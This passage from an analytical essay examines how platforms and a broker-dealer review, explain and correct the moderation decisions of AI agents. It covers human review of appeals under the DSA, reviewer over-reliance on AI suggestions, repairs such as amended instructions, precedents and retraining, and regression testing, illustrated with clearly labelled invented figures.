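A default decision is a poor remedy because it gives the platform no reason to think that the removal was wrong, and the platform may ignore it. The problem is worst for account suspensions. The Centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about them but obtained the content in fewer than 150, partly because platforms said they could not find it. Platforms could find the content if they kept the decision record described earlier.

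Winning after a full review does not guarantee that the platform will carry out the decision. Three civil society groups obtained more than 1,000 decisions about content that platforms had left up, and the Centre knew of only a handful that the platforms had carried out. Platforms have complied in other cases. For example, TikTok told the Centre that it had followed a recommendation to restore a Romanian user's post and remove the strike.

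The Centre took 65 days on average. At that pace, the pharmacist would get a decision on 21 December, 11 weeks after the removal. Even if the platform then restored her post, the news that a medicine was back in stock would be of little use. The strike would matter more than the post by then, and the platform should remove it and reverse any reduction in her reach.

### Does every complaint need a person?

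The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, wants users to be able to appeal and provide context, and human moderators to decide appeals promptly. This is one of eight recommendations in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (2026), by York and McSherry of the EFF. The EFF also wants companies to use automation to help moderators, not replace them, and to disclose when they use it. Companies should audit their systems for bias, especially in neglected languages, check their vendors and publish assessments of their effect on human rights. The EFF also recommends that lawmakers not require automated moderation or dictate platforms' technical choices.

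Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman argue in *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that Article 20 of the DSA does not require a person to review every complaint. They read "supervision" as allowing staff to oversee the system as a whole, and note that the law's recitals mention human review of complaint systems, not of each complaint. They also think universal review would be bad policy, because moderators are poorly paid and work to demanding quotas, so more cases would lead to more rubber-stamping. They would prefer a smaller, better-paid group of experts who review representative samples and use the results to improve the system. However, they think people who lose their accounts should generally be able to appeal to a person.

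Their case against rubber-stamping is stronger than their reading of the law. The bar on relying solely on automated means applies to the "decisions" that platforms send to complainants, each of which concerns an individual complaint. If an agent rejects the pharmacist's complaint and no person looks at it, an expert's review of other complaints does not obviously make that decision less automated. The question remains open in practice too. In *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, the Belgian MEP Arimont (2026) asked the Commission in January how it checks compliance with the bar, citing HateAid's finding that the success rate of internal complaints fell from 24% in 2024 to 7.2% in 2025.

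Scale is also a weaker argument for automating complaints than for automating first decisions. If a person spent five minutes on each of the 15.4 million complaints TikTok handled in the second half of 2025, the work would take about 1.28 million hours, or roughly 1,500 full-time reviewers. Griffin and Stallman put Facebook's moderation workforce at 15,000 in 2024, so this would be expensive but possible. At the same rate, reviewing the roughly 313 million measures TikTok took in that period would require about 30,000 people. Automation can also spare moderators from some deeply distressing material, as EFF acknowledges.

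*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, describes a compromise in which models decide easy cases and give human experts reasons to consider in hard ones. But someone has to recognise which cases are hard, and the agent in Case B probably treated the post as an easy one. An appeal helps because the post's author can explain what the agent missed, which helps identify the case as hard.

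### Time, information and authority

Human review adds little if the reviewer approves whatever the agent recommends. In a 2022 paper cited by *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), Green argued that this is what happens in practice under policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms. The courts in the GDPR cases ask whether the reviewer had the authority to change the decision and considered the relevant data. A reviewer also needs enough time to consider the data and exercise that authority.

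For Case B, the reviewer should see the whole post with any images, the clause in force on that day, the pharmacist's explanation and the pharmacist's files. If the agent relied on the pharmacist's old strike, the reviewer should know that too, but perhaps only after she has formed her own view of the post. She also needs more authority than the technical ability to reverse a decision. If her manager treats every reversal as an error to justify and every confirmation as normal work, she'll learn to confirm. A principal at the broker-dealer faces similar pressure to block content when a block can only annoy marketing but an approval can bring scrutiny from FINRA.

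A low reversal rate can mean that reviewers are deferring to the agent or that the agent is usually right. A better test of deference is to mix old cases with known answers into the queue, some with a wrong verdict from the agent, and count how many of the wrong verdicts reviewers correct.

### Do explanations help reviewers catch errors?

An explanation might show a reviewer where the agent went wrong, or it might persuade her that a wrong verdict is right. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), summarizing earlier research, explains that people who rely too much on automated advice follow bad advice and miss problems that the system did not flag. Explanations can increase this overreliance, but they reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone.

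The most relevant recent experiment is by Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*. They asked 450 people to report illegal posts through an interface modelled on a major platform's. Each participant saw 12 posts, two of them illegal under German law. The illegal posts involved banned symbols, incitement, hate speech or drug sales. Participants had to choose the legal provision that applied and explain why.

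One group worked without help. Another received a single suggested provision with a short reason, much like the explanation an agent attaches to its verdict. A third received arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected. Both AI-assisted groups received correct advice for one illegal post and deliberately wrong advice for the other. The wrong advice was sometimes close to the right provision, sometimes too broad and sometimes irrelevant.

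When the AI was wrong, people who saw arguments on both sides chose the right provision more often than people who saw one suggestion with a reason. Their mistakes were also closer to the right answer, especially when the wrong advice was close or too broad. The single suggestion made people faster when it was correct, but it did not improve the explanations they wrote and sometimes made them worse than explanations written without help. The participants were reporting posts, not deciding appeals, and professional moderators know the rules better. Still, matching a post to a rule is close to what a reviewer does in Case B.

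In *Explainability and Hate Speech* (2024), Calabrese, Neves and colleagues found that generic explanations did not change how fast professional moderators worked, and that moderators often ignored them. Structured explanations cut decision time by 7.4%, a modest gain that doesn't necessarily mean better decisions.

The effort needed to disagree with an AI decision also affects whether reviewers correct it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, or when they viewed AI favourably. A platform creates the same problem in its appeals if confirming a removal takes one click but reversing it requires a written justification. It could instead require a one-sentence reason for either decision.

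Trained reviewers may defer less than these experiments suggest. In the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine studies found over-reliance on automation and four did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. Studies of experts doing their usual work found much weaker evidence of over-reliance, or none. The survey's breakdown of the nine studies adds up to ten, so the counts are approximate, but the pattern is plausible. It is only partly reassuring, because a moderator with a quota has some of the same incentives as an online worker paid by the task.

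One remedy is to make reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* cites a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which this reduced over-reliance on the AI, although participants preferred and trusted the designs that did not require it. A platform can test both arrangements on past removals whose correct outcome it knows. The results below are invented.

| | Reviewer sees the agent's reason first | Reviewer decides first |
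|---|---|---|
| Wrong removals reversed | 120 of 200 (60%) | 150 of 200 (75%) |
| Right removals reversed by mistake | 10 of 200 (5%) | 24 of 200 (12%) |

Reviewers catch more of the agent's errors when they decide before seeing the reason, and the 15-point difference is well outside the 9-point margin of error. But they also restore more posts that break the rules. In 1,000 appeals, 300 of them against wrong removals, reviewers who saw the reason first would leave 120 lawful posts down and restore 35 violating ones, compared with 75 and 84 for reviewers who decided first. The totals are nearly the same, at 155 and 159 mistakes, so the platform has to decide which kind does more harm, and it might reasonably choose differently for drug sales than for political speech.

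Whichever order it uses, the platform should give reviewers reasons they can check quickly. A reviewer can check "The post says 'back in stock' and gives an address, which clause 4.2 treats as an offer" by reading the post, but she would have to trust the agent if the reason were only "The account shows signs of commercial activity".

### Four repairs

If the reviewer agrees with the pharmacist, the platform can restore the post, change the rule or the agent's instructions, give the agent examples to follow, or change the model. The speeds below are rough estimates.

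| Repair | Evidence of cause it needs | Speed | What it may break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the case | None | Minutes after the decision | Little else, unless the reviewer is wrong |
| Amend the rule or instructions | That their wording affects the verdict | Hours, or longer for public terms | Other decisions that depend on the same wording |
| Add precedents | That the agent has the right rule but misapplies it to this kind of case | Hours or days | Cases that resemble a precedent only on the surface |
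| Retrain or edit the model | That the fault persists when the instructions and context change | Weeks or months | Any decision the model makes |

A reviewer can reverse the removal of the pharmacist's post by judging only the post against the rule. The platform then has to mark the post as reviewed, or the agent may remove it again at the next check. Other pharmacists whose posts the agent removed for the same reason won't benefit unless the platform also finds and reviews those removals.

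**Amending the rule or the instructions** makes sense if the wording caused the removal. The platform can test this by changing the wording and rerunning the agent on her post, as in the earlier counterfactual tests. It should first decide which text is at fault. If clause 4.2 bans what she wrote, the agent applied the policy correctly, and the platform has to change the policy if it wants such posts to stay up. If the agent's private instructions treat every mention of stock as an offer, the platform can correct them without changing its terms.

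Rewording a model's instructions may have unintended effects, since models can change their verdicts when someone only reorders the rules or replaces "must not" with a synonym. Longer instructions also cannot settle a question on which the platform's own staff disagree. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that putting a policy into a model's instructions is not enough, because moderation also involves deliberation, appeals and interpreting a community's values.

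**Adding precedents** means storing decided cases for the agent to retrieve and read alongside the policy. The pharmacist's case could be stored as "A pharmacist announces the end of a shortage and advises patients to ask before switching. Leave up." Precedents suit a rule that is sound but hard to apply. The platform should confirm that the agent retrieves the precedent for similar posts and that the verdict changes when it does. If the agent already retrieves a good precedent and ignores it, adding another probably won't help.

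An illegal seller could imitate the precedent by adding a line of medical advice to an offer, so the platform should also run the agent on real offers and store, as a contrasting precedent, an offer that the agent should remove. Precedents also become outdated when the policy changes, and a wrong one can spread a single reviewer's mistake to thousands of posts. Griffin and Stallman doubt that platforms can maintain a consistent body of reasoned decisions, because content varies so much and the rules change constantly. Their doubt applies less to precedents that the platform can delete at will, but the platform still needs someone to delete them.

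**Retraining or editing the model** requires the strongest evidence. The platform should first confirm that the fault persists under different instructions and with good precedents. To edit particular features or weights, it also needs evidence from the model's internals. A deployer that rents its model can only report the fault to the vendor or switch models.

Retraining could also do the most widespread damage. In Gomez and colleagues' experiment, even a different random seed changed some verdicts, so a platform that retrained its model to correct its verdicts on posts about medicines could also change its verdicts on insults and jokes.

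Retraining can also preserve mistakes. Meta reportedly trains its models partly on past human decisions on appeals. If reviewers wrongly uphold 40% of mistaken removals, as in the invented test above, those removals enter the training data labeled as correct. Griffin and Stallman recommend that after a wrongful account ban, reviewers check and relabel the training examples that contributed to it. This is a good idea, but most platforms probably don't have the evidence to identify those examples.

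### A new instruction about "guaranteed"

In Case A, a FINRA examiner has pointed out that the firm's agent passed an advertisement promising "a guaranteed 7% a year" while blocking a similar one. The compliance team reruns the agent and finds that it allows the promise because there is a general risk warning at the bottom of the page. The team adds a sentence to the agent's instructions: "Block any advertisement that describes an investment as guaranteed, even if it carries a risk warning." The agent now blocks the advertisement on every run, so the repair appears to have worked.

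The firm also sells a "capital guaranteed" note, whose issuer is legally bound to repay the investor's capital when the note matures. Its advertisement names the issuer and explains that repayment depends on the issuer's ability to pay. Suppose the principals have established that the advertisement is lawful. The new instruction still blocks it because it describes an investment as guaranteed.

A regression test can reveal this before the firm puts the instruction into use. The firm keeps a set of old advertisements with the verdicts its principals consider correct. It runs the old and new versions of the agent on the whole set and examines every verdict that changes. In this invented example, the set contains 400 advertisements, 100 of which the agent should block.

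| Version of the instructions | Wrongly passed | Wrongly blocked | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, the original | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| 13, with the new sentence | 2 | 16 | 18 |
| 14, after revision | 3 | 9 | 12 |

Version 13 corrects four wrongful passes but creates seven wrongful blocks, all for capital-guaranteed notes. If the team had tested only the advertisement that the examiner complained about, it would have missed all seven. The team then writes version 14: "Block any advertisement that guarantees a return. A guarantee of capital may pass if the advertisement names the guarantor and clearly states the limits of the guarantee." The seven notes pass again, but so does one misleading note whose limits are in tiny print. The team sends advertisements for such notes to a principal until it has a better solution.

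Because verdicts vary between runs, the firm needs to test each advertisement several times. Ten runs for each of two versions would total 8,000, which a broker-dealer could afford. A platform would need to choose its test cases more carefully.

A regression test finds only problems that the set contains. If capital guaranteed notes make up a share s of the firm's advertisements, the chance that a random set of n contains none is:

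P(none) = (1 − s)ⁿ

The chance that a random set of 400 advertisements includes none for the note is below 0.1% if such advertisements make up 2% of the total, about 13% if they make up 0.5%, and 67% if they make up 0.1%. If the firm launched the note last week, the chance is 100% for a set drawn from older advertisements. The firm should therefore add examples of each product it sells and every decision that a person has reversed. It should also set aside some advertisements that the team does not use while writing instructions, because the wording may otherwise work only on the examples the team used.

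### What authors learn from an explanation

A good explanation could also prevent the next violation. On Reddit, volunteer moderators remove posts and can choose whether to explain why. Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert analysed 32 million Reddit posts in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (2019) and found that explanations were associated with lower odds of users having later posts removed. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots, which is encouraging for platforms that want to automate them.

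The study was observational. Moderators may have been more willing to explain a removal to people who seemed likely to improve, and communities that explain removals may differ in other ways. Statistical controls reduce these problems but do not eliminate them.

A separate survey by Jhaver and colleagues the same year asked 907 Reddit users about a post that moderators had removed a few hours earlier. About 37% did not understand why it was removed, and only 18% agreed that the removal was appropriate. Users who had received an explanation, or had read the community's rules, were more likely to consider the removal fair and to say they would post again. These findings provide some evidence of how explanations affect trust, but less of how they affect compliance.

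A 2024 study by Jhaver, Rathi and Saha extends these findings but doesn't directly repeat the earlier work. It examined bystanders using 85.5 million posts from two large Reddit communities. People who had seen explanations given to others became more active than similar people who had not, though more activity doesn't necessarily mean fewer violations.

Removal may also change behaviour by itself. In 2023 Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West studied 412 million Facebook comments by comparing those just above and just below the score at which an automated system intervened. This design is closer to an experiment because comments on either side of the threshold are very similar. Deleting a comment reduced its author's later rule-breaking. A study of explanations therefore has to compare explained removals with unexplained ones, as the 2019 study did. Otherwise, researchers will attribute the effect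 of the removal to the explanation.

Fewer later removals are a good result only if the original removal was right. If the platform wrongly removes the pharmacist's post and clearly explains that it counts stock announcements as offers, she may stop announcing when medicines are available. Removals would then fall because lawful information was suppressed. They would also fall if drug sellers used the explanation to avoid detection. To tell these outcomes apart, a platform would have to read what these users posted next, including posts its agent left up.

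### What organisations learn from reversals

A platform that records only "restored" after a successful appeal loses most of what the reviewer learned. The reviewer should also record whether the error came from missing context, an outdated policy, a bad instruction, or a clear rule that the agent misapplied. This classification is a hypothesis until someone tests it. If reviewers attribute 40 of 100 reversals about medicines to missing context, the platform should try giving the agent the author's profession before considering retraining the model.

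Outside bodies can reveal patterns too. Appeals Centre Europe has begun to report the policy areas in which it most often disagrees with platforms, and plans to say more about the reasons for its decisions. Its figure of 65% for restricted goods is a good reason for the platform in Case B to audit its removals of posts about medicines, including those nobody challenged.

The broker-dealer has no such source of complaints. If its agent blocks a lawful advertisement, the marketing writer may rewrite it, and the firm never learns that the agent was wrong. The firm could give writers a text box for appeals and require a principal to answer within two days. It should also have principals review a random sample of the blocks that nobody disputes, because a writer who has failed to overturn a few may have stopped appealing.
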